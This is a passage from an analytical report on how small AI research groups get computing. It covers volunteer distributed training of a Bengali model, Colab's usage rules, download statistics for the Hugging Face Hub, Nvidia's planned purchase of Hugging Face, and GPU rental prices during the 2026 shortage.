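One way around the limits of a single session is to combine many. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) tried this with volunteers in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations*. Most of the team worked at the Russian technology company Yandex, at Hugging Face or at Russian universities. They chose Bengali for their model because the language has more than 230 million native speakers but had few pretrained models. They argued that researchers often have to work on problems for which somebody has already released a model, rather than the ones that most need solving.

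Ordinary methods for training on many GPUs assume identical machines with fast, reliable connections, but volunteers' machines vary widely and can disconnect at any time. In the team's system, each device processes its own examples and adds up gradients at its own pace. Once the devices have together processed a set number of examples, they average their gradients, all make the same update to the parameters, and start the next round. A slow GPU contributes fewer examples without delaying the others. A machine with no GPU but a good connection can help with the averaging. The devices average in small groups so that one dropped connection doesn't ruin the whole round.

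Thirty Bengali speakers and ten other volunteers joined in. They used 91 devices in all, some their own computers and others provided by free cloud services such as Colab and Kaggle. Usually 15 to 35 were running at once. Training took eight days. It would have taken about 14 days on eight V100s, which were expensive data-centre GPUs.

The table compares the finished model, sahajBERT, with three existing models on two tests. The first is finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, and the second is sorting news articles by topic. Both are scored out of 100.

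| Model | Training languages | Finding names | Sorting news |
|---|---|---|---|
| sahajBERT | Bengali | 95.5 | 92.0 |
| XLM-R Large | 100 languages | 96.5 | 90.1 |
| IndicBERT | 12 languages, including Bengali | 92.5 | 74.5 |
| bnRoBERTa | Bengali | 82.3 | 80.9 |

XLM-R had 560 million parameters, compared with sahajBERT's 17 million, and its makers trained it on 500 data-centre GPUs. Matching it in one language with borrowed hardware is impressive, though XLM-R also covered 99 other languages.

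Diskin and colleagues added 16 cloud T4s to the volunteers' devices. If the T4s ran throughout, they contributed 128 GPU-days. The median volunteer device contributed about a day and a half, and 91 devices at that rate would contribute about 137 days. The volunteers' true total was probably higher, because some gave more than 200 hours, but the organisers' machines clearly supplied a large part of the computing. The project also needed engineers who could write a new training system, and few small groups have such engineers.

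Pooling works best for small models. The devices have to exchange a gradient for every parameter at each training step. Even with 17 million parameters, the average device used nearly 7 gigabytes of internet traffic an hour, about as much as high-quality video. A model the size of XLM-R would require sending about 33 times as many gradients. In the team's controlled tests, slow connections made training about 2.5 times slower until the software divided the work more efficiently.

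### How Google's rules steer use

Repeating the Bengali experiment on free Colab machines would probably break the rules. The April 2024 version of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* barred free users from "running distributed computing workers", which seems to describe what the volunteers did. It also barred them from controlling the machine remotely, training chess programs, or working mainly through a web page other than the notebook. Paying customers could do all of these.

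A second list of restrictions applied to everyone, paying or not. It banned mining cryptocurrency, cracking passwords, running denial-of-service attacks (flooding a website with traffic until it fails), sharing files by torrent, using several accounts to get around the limits, and creating deepfakes (fabricated videos or images of real people). Users accept these restrictions under terms that Google last revised in May 2024 (Google, 2024). The terms refer to the list without repeating it, so Google can change the rules for millions of users by editing a web page.

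Google did roughly this in 2022, when it added deepfakes to the list without announcing the change publicly, as Input's *Google quietly bans deepfakes on its Colab coding platform* reported. People had been training deepfakes on Colab because good ones need large models, which often don't fit on a home graphics card. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* called Colab probably the best free option. Users of DeepFaceLab, a popular deepfake program, began to see a warning that Google might restrict their access. Users of the less common FaceSwap saw no warning, which suggests that Google was looking for particular software rather than for deepfakes in general.

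Google's motive is unclear. Matt Tora, one of FaceSwap's developers, didn't think Google was acting out of ethical concerns, according to The Decoder. He assumed Google wanted to save the GPUs for AI researchers, which he found understandable, although he was sad to lose the option for his own users. The rest of the list makes his guess plausible, since chess training harms nobody but uses a lot of computing.

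No one has measured well what the ban achieved. The Decoder expected it to make little difference to the spread of deepfakes because other companies rented out powerful GPUs fairly cheaply, and Input thought such bans were practically impossible to enforce. If they were right, the rule mainly stopped people who couldn't or wouldn't pay for GPUs, and a determined fraudster can presumably afford a few GPU-hours. The ban may also have hindered researchers who make deepfakes to test detectors. At least one other notebook provider, marimo, now forbids deepfakes too, and the list in its *molab restrictions on use* (2026) closely resembles Colab's.

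So a provider of free computing can favour some users over others, which is very hard to do with open-source code that anyone can copy. But the deepfake ban was easy to apply because people made most deepfakes with a few well-known programs. A rule against reckless capabilities research would be much harder to apply, because code that fine-tunes a model to be more capable looks almost the same as code that fine-tunes it to refuse dangerous requests.

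Google can also choose whom to subsidise. In April 2026, according to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, students and staff at universities in the United States could get the paid Pro plan free for a year while supplies lasted. By October the offer had closed to new applicants. Google says it limits free use in order to serve "students and under-resourced groups around the world", but it offered the free year of Pro only to people at American universities.

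### Do free notebooks bring more people into research?

They probably do, but there appears to be no causal study of the question. We can't tell from the user numbers, because some of those 10 million people would have found a GPU somewhere else. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers on large general-purpose models tended to attract more citations when their authors had more computing. This correlation may partly reflect well-funded groups being good at research for other reasons. It also concerns computing in general, and an afternoon on a T4 may be too little to affect such papers at all.

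The American student offer could make a decent natural experiment, much as the release of TensorFlow did for Rock. A researcher could compare students at American universities with similar students in Canada, who never had the free plan, and see whether the gap in published notebooks, Kaggle entries or papers changed when the offer began and again when it ended. Google could study this even better, because it knows which users asked for a GPU and didn't get one.

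## The model hub: Hugging Face

A borrowed GPU can adapt a model but can rarely train a good one from scratch, so most small projects start from a model someone else has trained. They usually find it on the Hub, a website owned by the company Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the Hub back to 2019, when it offered PyTorch versions of two early language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2. By September 2026 it had more than three million models and 18 million users, according to *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (The Indian Express, 2026). Most of the models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, even if the developer keeps the data and code private.

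### Downloading, adapting and uploading a model

Suppose a town council wants a program that forwards each resident's email to the right department. An employee searches the Hub for a small language model and reads its model card, a page that describes what the model does and what its licence allows. The employee can then use Transformers, Hugging Face's free software library, to download the model by name and load it in a few lines of Python.

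The model contains a lot of information about language but none about the council's departments, so the employee fine-tunes it on old emails labelled with the department that dealt with them. The council can upload the fine-tuned model to the Hub with a tag naming the original, and another council can use it as a starting point.

Most of the saving is in computing. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, by the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. A free T4 GPU running at 30% of its peak speed would need almost ten years to do that. The same GPU could fine-tune the model on 10 million tokens, which might be a few thousand emails repeated several times, in less than an hour. Many people save even more by training only a small add-on called an adapter, as QLoRA does.

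Quantisation, another common way to adapt a model, stores each parameter in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Four bits can represent only 16 values. If a group of parameters lies between −0.8 and 0.7, for example, the 16 values could be −0.8, −0.7 and so on up to 0.7, and a parameter of 0.337 would become 0.3. A model with seven billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which only just fits on a T4. At four bits it takes up about 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. The rounding can change how a model behaves, so theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* advises companies to test a quantised version separately from the original.

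Volunteers and small firms do most of this repackaging. GGUF is a popular file format for running quantised models on ordinary computers. By the summer of 2026, the Hub held 28,531 GGUF conversions of models from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, but Qwen itself had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026).

### From Google and Meta to volunteers and Chinese companies

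Longpre and colleagues, a team of nine that includes four Hugging Face employees, had access to the company's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of downloads, or about 2.2 billion.

Old models still posed a problem because forgotten software keeps downloading them automatically. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for running language models, download a small Meta model that hardly anyone uses every time they run. For most comparisons of market share, the team therefore counted a download only if the model was less than a year old when it was downloaded.

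Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads before late 2022, but a marginal share by 2025. The team also paid annotators to research 2,875 of the most popular models in detail. The table shows each type of publisher's share of those models' downloads, in rounded percentages.

| Publisher | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69 | 45 | 42 | 37 |
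| Unaffiliated users | 17 | 34 | 40 | 39 |
| Universities | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online communities | 0 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Non-profits | 5 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Much of the change followed the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. Thousands of people made adapters that gave its pictures a particular style, and others downloaded them. The people making adapters were building on an expensive model rather than training a rival to it, so the table overstates how far ordinary users could do without large developers. But the decline of Google, Meta and OpenAI still appears when Longpre and colleagues credit an adapted model's downloads to the developer of the original, so labelling doesn't fully explain it.

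Chinese companies were the next to gain. Among models published between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14%. Concentration, which had been falling, began to rise again in 2025. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, one of the team's measures, is the sum of the developers' squared market shares. Four developers with a quarter of the market each give an index of 0.25, while one with 70% and three with 10% each give 0.52.

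Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, looked at a much narrower group, about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. They left out image generators and the small specialised models that get many downloads without advancing the technology much. In this group, Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025, and by March 2026 they led by 1.15 billion to 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total, so the Chinese lead is largely due to one company.

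People also build on Qwen more than on any other model family. The share of new fine-tuned models and other adaptations built on Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share built on Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Llama's decline suggests that developers can leave a model family within two years, though they may find it hard once their tools and adapters depend on it.

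Raw download totals make large models look unpopular, because small ones are cheaper to run and easier to test with. To correct for this, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. Among models with one to five billion parameters, the tenth most popular had 24,000 downloads after a week. Qwen3.5-4B had 166,000, which gives it a score of about 7. OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model scored 19 after a week and 20 after six months, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. By this measure, some large American models are very popular for their size, even though Qwen has far more total downloads.

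*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees among 1.86 million models on the Hub. Two models adapted from the same parent tend to resemble each other more than either resembles the parent, which suggests that many people adapt models in similar ways. One common change is from several languages to English alone. The Hub makes it easy to adapt a model for a neglected language, as the Bengali volunteers did, but the typical adaptation moves towards English. Licences also tend to become more permissive further down the tree, often in breach of the original terms.

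### What people download

Hugging Face published its own analysis in August 2026. According to The AI Wire's summary, 1.5% of the Hub's 2.96 million model repositories (the folders that store models) account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% have fewer than 200 downloads each. That 1.5% is still about 44,000 repositories, so the concentration is less extreme than it sounds. Most of the rest are probably experiments, duplicates and homework that their creators never expected anyone else to use.

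Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. theCUBE Research notes that the 83% covers only repositories that declare a parameter count. None of the 25 most downloaded models came out in 2026, and thirteen date from 2022. Only one of them is also among the 25 most "liked", because people tend to like impressive new models and download old, reliable ones.

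The most downloaded model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model. It doesn't write text, but turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A company's website search can use it to match the question "How do I return shoes?" with a page headed "Refund policy". Software downloaded it about 1.55 billion times in seven months.

Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* breaks down the 3,000 most downloaded models in a July 2026 snapshot by task. Models that generate text had only 17.6% of the downloads. Models that compare, search or rank text had about 28% combined, and models that recognize speech or read text and other content from images were also common.

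Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, but the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users moved to very large models, while half of all downloads were still of models with 406 million parameters or fewer. At 16 bits per parameter, a 406-million-parameter model takes up less than one gigabyte, while a model of the mean size would take up about 42 gigabytes, nearly three times the memory of a free T4 GPU.

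Much of the activity on the Hub is therefore small, applied work such as search, sorting and transcription. A frontier developer may use an embedding model too, but downloading a four-year-old one doesn't help it build a more capable chatbot.

These totals exaggerate small models' lead, partly because developers publish so many more of them. Hugging Face (2026) noted in a March review that, by Lambert and Brand's measure, the typical model among the ten most popular with one to nine billion parameters has only about four times as many downloads as its counterpart among the ten most popular with more than 100 billion. And most people who want to use a very large model send their requests to a company that runs it instead of downloading it themselves.

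### Why download counts mislead

Friedman explains that the Hub measures a model's downloads by counting requests for certain files, such as the model's short configuration file. The count includes requests for information about a file that don't transfer its contents. A program can therefore add to the total by checking whether its saved copy is up to date, so a "download" doesn't necessarily mean that a person obtained the model.

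Automated tests inflate the count further. A test that runs on a fresh machine fifty times a day and fetches the model each time would add 1,500 downloads a month, perhaps without anyone having used the model for anything. AI agents have begun to add traffic as well. Hugging Face now tracks coding agents that call the Hub directly, and the share of that traffic from Anthropic's Claude Code went from 67.8% in April 2026 to 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July, according to The AI Wire. Swings that large suggest that a few heavy users or a change in one program can move the figures a lot.

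Download counts can also understate use, because a saved copy can be run many times. A hospital that downloads a model once and runs it on 100,000 X-rays adds one download. A cloud company can serve millions of customers from a single download. Lambert and Brand compared downloads with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models on other companies' servers. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which came out in December 2025, handled 27% of the open-model text on OpenRouter by January, without a comparable rise in downloads. The OpenRouter data are limited too, because its customers are not typical of all AI users and Lambert and Brand could see only the ten most used open models each month.

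Download totals depend heavily on how downloads are counted. The 3,000 models in Friedman's data had 2.81 billion downloads in 30 days, more than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years. The Hub has grown since then, but much of the gap must come from repeated requests, which the public counter includes and Longpre and colleagues removed. In those 30 days, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone had 255 million downloads, or 14 for every user Hugging Face claims.

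Estimates of China's share differ for similar reasons.

| Source | Chinese share of downloads | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 17% | Models of all kinds published between August 2024 and August 2025, with repeated downloads removed |
| Hugging Face | 41% | Downloads in the year before March 2026 |
| Lambert and Brand | 56% | About 1,500 prominent language models, November 2023 to March 2026 |

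(The 56% is Lambert and Brand's Chinese total divided by their total for China, the United States and Europe.) In the first row, a volunteer's quantised copy of a Qwen model counts as the volunteer's. Lambert and Brand have no category for volunteers and track only the original developers' models. None of the three figures is wrong, but anyone who quotes one should explain what it counts.

Even Hugging Face seems to have made a mistake in its March review, where it claims that the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total, account for 49.6% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same percentage for the 2,875 models they studied closely, each of which had been in the weekly top 200 at some point, so the true top 200 must have a smaller share. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence*, now under review at a journal, calls the concentration it measures "download-based",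 which is more careful than the first version's "economic power".

### Concentrated suppliers, unknown users

Even a perfect count of downloads per model would show only whose models people choose, and little about who gains from them. Supply can be concentrated while use is widespread, or the reverse. For example, one hub could have a million downloads, 99% of them for a single model, made by half a million students, clinics and small firms. Another could have a million downloads split equally among a thousand models, but all made by a single corporation's servers.

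One analysis on Hugging Face's blog attributes 80% of all downloads from the Hub to 50 publishers. The evidence about users is much thinner. Longpre and colleagues deliberately kept no information on individual users, which was a sensible way to protect their privacy. Hugging Face reports that people tend to use models from their own region most, and that more than 30% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have verified accounts. But an account could belong to an entire research department or to a single employee.

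Judging by downloads, most of the Hub's users are probably applied and academic. They can also gain a great deal relative to what they had before, because a downloaded model gives them the results of years of computing they could never have afforded. A company that can train its own models gains much less from downloading one.

But the Hub offers more to people who already have powerful computers. Anyone can download a trillion-parameter model, but few universities can run one at full precision, let alone fine-tune it. The compute cluster is again a complement, which may explain why the mean size of downloaded models has grown so much faster than the median. Some users of the largest models are doing capabilities research. The AI Wire reports that most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters in 2026 were built on Chinese ones, so their developers skipped the most expensive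 stage of training. In Longpre and colleagues' figures, each of those developers would appear as a handful of downloads at most, the same as a student.

Researchers also need more than the parameters. A team trying to find where a model learned a false claim has to search the training data, and that has become harder. In Longpre and colleagues' sample, models with publicly available training data fell from 79% of downloads in 2022 to about 39% in 2025. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, which uses the Hub to publish its training data and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training (Ai2, 2026). Other researchers can compare the checkpoints to see when an ability first appears. Safety researchers can also examine the inside of an open-weight model in ways that the owner of a closed one doesn't permit.

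### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train and run these models, confirmed that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Around $11.9 billion is for the company, and about $1 billion is in shares meant to retain staff. Investors had valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion in 2023, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*.

Nvidia has reason to want a thriving Hub, because the more free models people download, the more hardware they need to run them. Nvidia and its rival AMD each published more than 200 new open models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, partly to show what their chips can do. Nvidia would gain little by charging for downloads or removing other developers' models, since that would give people less reason to buy GPUs.

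Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised as much in a blog post. He wrote that the Hub would keep accepting open models from every developer and supporting other companies' chips and clouds, and that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. The Indian Express reports that critics soon noticed that Nvidia could keep all these promises and still make models run best on its own chips. For example, engineers at the Hub might have a popular new model running smoothly on Nvidia's GPUs on the day of release and on AMD's a month later. AMD's customers would still have access, but some would probably switch to Nvidia.

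Rival chip makers would face the same hold-up problem they faced when Meta controlled PyTorch, but this time the owner would be Nvidia, their main competitor. They may invest less as a result, even if Nvidia never does anything unfair. Nvidia would presumably also gain access to the Hub's internal records, which show what developers download in far more detail than the public counter does.

If Nvidia favoured itself too openly, users could leave. Model files are easy to copy, the Transformers library is open source, and other hubs exist, including ModelScope in China. Moving would still be a nuisance, because much software fetches models from the Hub by name, and somebody would have to pay to store and deliver millions of large files. A small laboratory would find this harder than a company with its own engineers and servers. Researchers therefore have some protection against losing access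 completely, but less against the Hub gradually favouring Nvidia's hardware.

The US Department of Justice has asked whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report from October carried by NDTV. The department has been investigating Nvidia's wider conduct for years. It has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia promised to keep that software open too. The inquiries may not lead to any action, and Kirkwood (2025), in *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power*, described earlier antitrust efforts against the company in several countries as largely stalled.

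Huang has since resigned. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* reports that Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, responded in November by pledging to keep fighting for open-source AI, but gave no details of any talks with Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive. A blog post by a former chief executive is a weak guarantee, and regulators could provide a stronger one by making neutrality a condition of the sale. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that in early December Nvidia still aimed to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, with the Hub remaining independent and giving Nvidia's chips no preference.

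## Rented GPUs: falling prices, then the shortage of 2026

A researcher whose downloaded model won't fit on a free T4 can rent a larger GPU by the hour. Companies quote prices per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), and most comparisons use the H100, a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. It has 80 gigabytes of memory and about 15 times the T4's peak speed in half precision. Nvidia has since released faster chips, including the Blackwell generation, but many people still train models on H100s because they are good value.

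### Four ways to rent

On-demand rental is the simplest. The customer starts a machine, pays a fixed price for each hour and switches it off.

Interruptible, or spot, rental is cheaper, but the provider can take the machine back at short notice. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports a typical discount of about 46% in November 2026 for the group of chips that includes the H100. Spot rental suits training runs that save their progress. If a program saves once an hour and the provider interrupts it 40 times during an 800-hour job, it loses about half an hour each time, or 20 hours in total. Renting the machine for those extra hours costs far less than the discount saves. A chatbot that customers expect to answer at any time needs machines that the provider can't take back.

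A GPU marketplace is a website where many owners offer their GPUs to the public, and Vast.ai is a well-known example. In August 2025 the start-up Lightning AI announced a marketplace that lets customers compare hyperscalers with neoclouds (Jones, 2025, *Startup Lightning AI launches GPU rental marketplace that compares processors*). Hyperscalers are the giant cloud businesses of companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, usually for less than hyperscalers charge.

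A customer with a long contract pays for a set number of GPUs for months or years, whether or not it uses them. Most of the money in the market goes through such contracts, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Smaller AI companies tend to sign for one to three years, while frontier developers sign for four or five and may take tens of thousands of GPUs at once. Providers like these large deals because banks will lend them money to build a data centre once a reliable customer has promised to pay for it.

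Some customers combine several ways of renting computing power. Iambic Therapeutics, a drug discovery company, trains its models on reserved GPUs at Lambda, where it typically spends $500,000 to $1 million a month. For training, it needs identical GPUs with fast connections between them. It runs most of its finished models on Amazon Web Services (AWS) because that work comes in bursts, an employee explained in Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*.

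### Why one chip has so many prices

The table gives H100 prices per GPU-hour at the end of February 2026, from Alpha One Index's *Cloud GPU Pricing Index*.

| Provider | On-demand | Interruptible | Smallest order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | $1.87 to $3.50 | not listed | 1 GPU |
| RunPod | $2.49 | $1.89 | 1 GPU |
| Lambda | $2.99 | not listed | 8 GPUs |
| Google Cloud | $3.67 | $2.25 | 8 GPUs |

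For a small group, the minimum order matters more than the hourly rate. A student can rent one GPU on Vast.ai for $1.87 an hour, but the minimum for an on-demand H100 machine in Google's row is eight GPUs at $3.67 each, or about $29 an hour. Those eight GPUs are in one machine and can exchange gradients quickly during training.

Providers also offer different levels of service. In the video *GPU Pricing*, an executive at the cloud company Akamai explains that the cheapest offers leave monitoring and management to the customer. A provider that is slow to replace faulty hardware could also leave a customer offline for weeks. Akamai has an interest in selling the more expensive service, but the differences are real. A PhD student may be happy to spend a Saturday restarting a broken machine to save $200, but a company with paying users probably won't be.

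For these reasons, prices vary widely. In early November 2026, Sarı found the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, renting for $2.09 an hour from Beam and $13.78 from Microsoft.

### The fall from 2023 to 2025

The launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 set off a rush for GPUs. By April 2023, AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle were limiting how many GPUs customers could have, according to Holmes and Gardizy's *AI Developers Stymied by Server Shortage at AWS, Microsoft, Google*, as relayed by IT Brew's *Major cloud providers can’t keep up with demand for AI hardware* (2023). Roman Chernin, a co-founder of Nebius, recalled at an event held by The Information that start-ups signed three- or four-year contracts during the shortage without knowing whether they would last that long.

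SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 prices since then, and publishes some of its figures alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index is an average that combines listed prices with a survey of contracts. The ranges cover the middle half of prices.

| Period | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | no figure | $2.65 to $3.30 |
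| April to June 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20 to $2.50 |
| April to June 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50 to $3.00 | $1.80 to $2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.45 to $1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20 to $3.00 | $1.50 to $2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00 to $2.70 |
| April 2026 | no figure | sold out | $2.10 to $2.70 |

Prices fell because supply grew. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) reports that more than 300 new providers entered the market, and IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* notes that AWS cut its H100 price by about 44% in June 2025. Crosley's headline figure was a 64% drop, from $8 an hour to $2.85, but this overstates the fall for most of the market because few large customers had been paying $8. Between late 2023 and October 2025, the composite index fell by 57%, but the middle of the one-year contract range fell by only 43%, from about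 $3 to $1.70.

### The rise of 2026

The one-year contract price for H100s rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months, an increase of 38%, although most observers had expected H100s to keep getting cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to AI agents that write software, which use far more computing than a person chatting with a model. It also cites image and video generators and the growing use of open-weight models. Memory chips became much more expensive at the same time, so some providers delayed buying new servers.

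The shortage was worse than the price suggests. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none left, and some customers were subletting parts of their own clusters. By then other customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. SemiAnalysis has a financial interest in this market. It arranges rentals and sells price data, and it ended the article with "Long NBIS", which apparently means it was betting on Nebius's shares. But its price survey covers more than 100 buyers and sellers, and other reports from the same months agree with it.

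The increase was fairly modest compared with earlier prices. In March 2026 the middle of the contract range was the same as in spring 2024 and well below its 2023 level. That price was high mainly because the H100 was by then about four years old, and chips have usually lost much of their value by that age.

Prices stayed high for most of the year. A separate index from the company Ornn reached a record of $2.94 on 25 May and then fell by 3% to 9%, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of completed rentals at neoclouds was $2.74, up 4.6% in a month, while the median advertised on-demand rate was $3.53. By early November, Sarı's median was $3.92 for on-demand GPUs and $3.26 for reserved ones. That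 month IREN, a company that builds data centres, told investors that it had signed up H100s at double their original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*.

The market seems to have turned towards the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. According to Waters (2026), in *The Pump Before the Dump*, SemiAnalysis reported on 25 November that Elon Musk's company SpaceX had cut what it charged for Blackwell chips by as much as 35%. Five weeks earlier, Musk had told investors that every hyperscaler was pestering SpaceX for more computing. Waters seems convinced that the AI boom is about to end, so his interpretation of the price cut deserves more caution than the report of it.

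Cheaper Blackwells should eventually lower H100 prices too, but it is too early to tell by how much. On 3 December, 24 of the 82 listings on *Cloud GPU Rental Live*, a price tracker that earns commission on rentals, were at least 20% below their median price for the previous 90 days. The tracker covers many kinds of chip and provides little information about contracts.

### Why the price series disagree

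The October figures of $2.74 and $3.53 measure different things. The first is based on rentals that customers paid for, with more weight given to large ones. The second is the median of 36 advertised prices from 34 providers, so an expensive provider with few customers counts as much as a cheap one with thousands.

Suppose three providers list an H100 at $2, $4 and $6 an hour. The cheapest rents out 90% of the hours, and the other two split the rest equally. The median advertised price is $4, but the average price paid is $2.30. Both numbers are correct, and either can rise with little or no change in the other. If the $4 provider raised its price to $5, the median would rise by 25% and the average by only five cents.

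Advertised prices also react slowly to demand. Providers usually leave an on-demand price unchanged for months, so when demand rises they run out of GPUs before they change the price. This probably explains why the composite index in SemiAnalysis' table was $2.80 in both November 2025 and March 2026, although contracts became much more expensive in between. Researchers can't rent at the listed price if other customers have taken every machine offered at it.

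The H100 price of $1.70 in October 2025 was negotiated for a year's commitment, while the $3.92 price in November 2026 was advertised for an hour's rental, so the difference between them doesn't show how much prices rose. Comparisons are safest within one series, and SemiAnalysis' contract figures up to April 2026 give the clearest evidence of the rise.

### What an 800-hour project costs

An 800 GPU-hour project might take 100 hours on a machine with eight H100s. If each chip reaches 30% of its peak speed, the project does about as much arithmetic as a thousand full sessions on a free T4. That is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on roughly 140 billion tokens, which is serious research but tiny by a frontier developer's standards.

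| Rate | Per GPU-hour | 800 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $1,360 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $1,880 |
| Completed neocloud rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $2,192 |
| Median advertised on-demand rate, October 2026 | $3.53 | $2,824 |

The rise in the contract rate adds $520 to the price of 800 GPU-hours. A well-funded American laboratory would hardly notice, since a researcher there earns more than that in a week. The increase would matter more in Kano, where HausaNLP works. A group with a fixed budget of $1,360 could buy 800 hours at the old rate but 579 at the new one, so it would have to drop more than a quarter of its experiments.

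But the contract rate is only available to customers who commit for a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so one H100 at $2.35 an hour costs about $20,600, with perhaps a quarter of that due in advance. A group that needs 800 hours and pays for 8,760 would waste most of its money. At October's median advertised rate, on-demand rental is cheaper for anyone who would use the GPU less than about two-thirds of the time. Low contract prices mostly help companies with enough work to keep their GPUs busy day and night.

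### Who got GPUs in spring 2026

The Information's *Microsoft Tightens Grip on GPUs, Pressuring AI Customers* (24 April 2026), by Holmes, Gardizy and Stephanie Palazzolo, reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting GPUs to their own teams and bigger customers, and that start-ups backed by leading investors were scrambling for what remained. Wallstreetcn's *算力 “阶级森严”?* (2026) relays many of the details.

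Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, sorted its customers into three tiers. About 1,000 of the biggest spenders had priority. Customers who spent less but still had their own sales representative came next, and Microsoft left the smallest to outside distributors. Anyone who wanted Blackwell chips had to rent at least 1,000 of them for a year. At $3.70 per chip per hour, a price that one start-up paid that spring, the minimum rental would cost about $32 million.

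Microsoft also monitored how much pay-as-you-go customers used their GPUs, and could withdraw access if the machines stood idle for a few hours. The rule makes sense during a shortage, but it suits a busy website better than a research project, because researchers often train a model for two days and then spend a week working out why it failed.

The start-up that paid $3.70 was Krea, which makes image generation software. It had rented several hundred Blackwell chips for six months at $2.80 an hour each, and wanted more to train new models from scratch. Some sales representatives stopped answering its calls, and others demanded three-year contracts. Krea eventually signed a one-year contract for 32% more than it had paid before. Lightning AI had about 40,000 GPUs online, and about 40 customers had requested a total of 400,000. Some of them had presumably asked several providers for the same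 GPUs, so the true shortfall was probably smaller.

Providers had done much the same in 2023, when they favoured their own teams and major customers such as OpenAI. In 2026 the growth of Anthropic and other large developers left even less capacity for everyone else. These developers were also renewing the contracts on their old H100s, which smaller customers could otherwise have rented.

Some of the evidence comes from unnamed people inside the companies, and Microsoft didn't immediately reply when MT Newswires asked about it. But Krea's chief executive spoke on the record and gave exact prices, and SemiAnalysis independently found the same conditions. A bigger limitation is that the complaints come from start-ups, and nobody seems to have surveyed university groups. Most of those groups presumably did worse than Krea, which struggled to rent a few hundred GPUs even though it had raised $83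 million.

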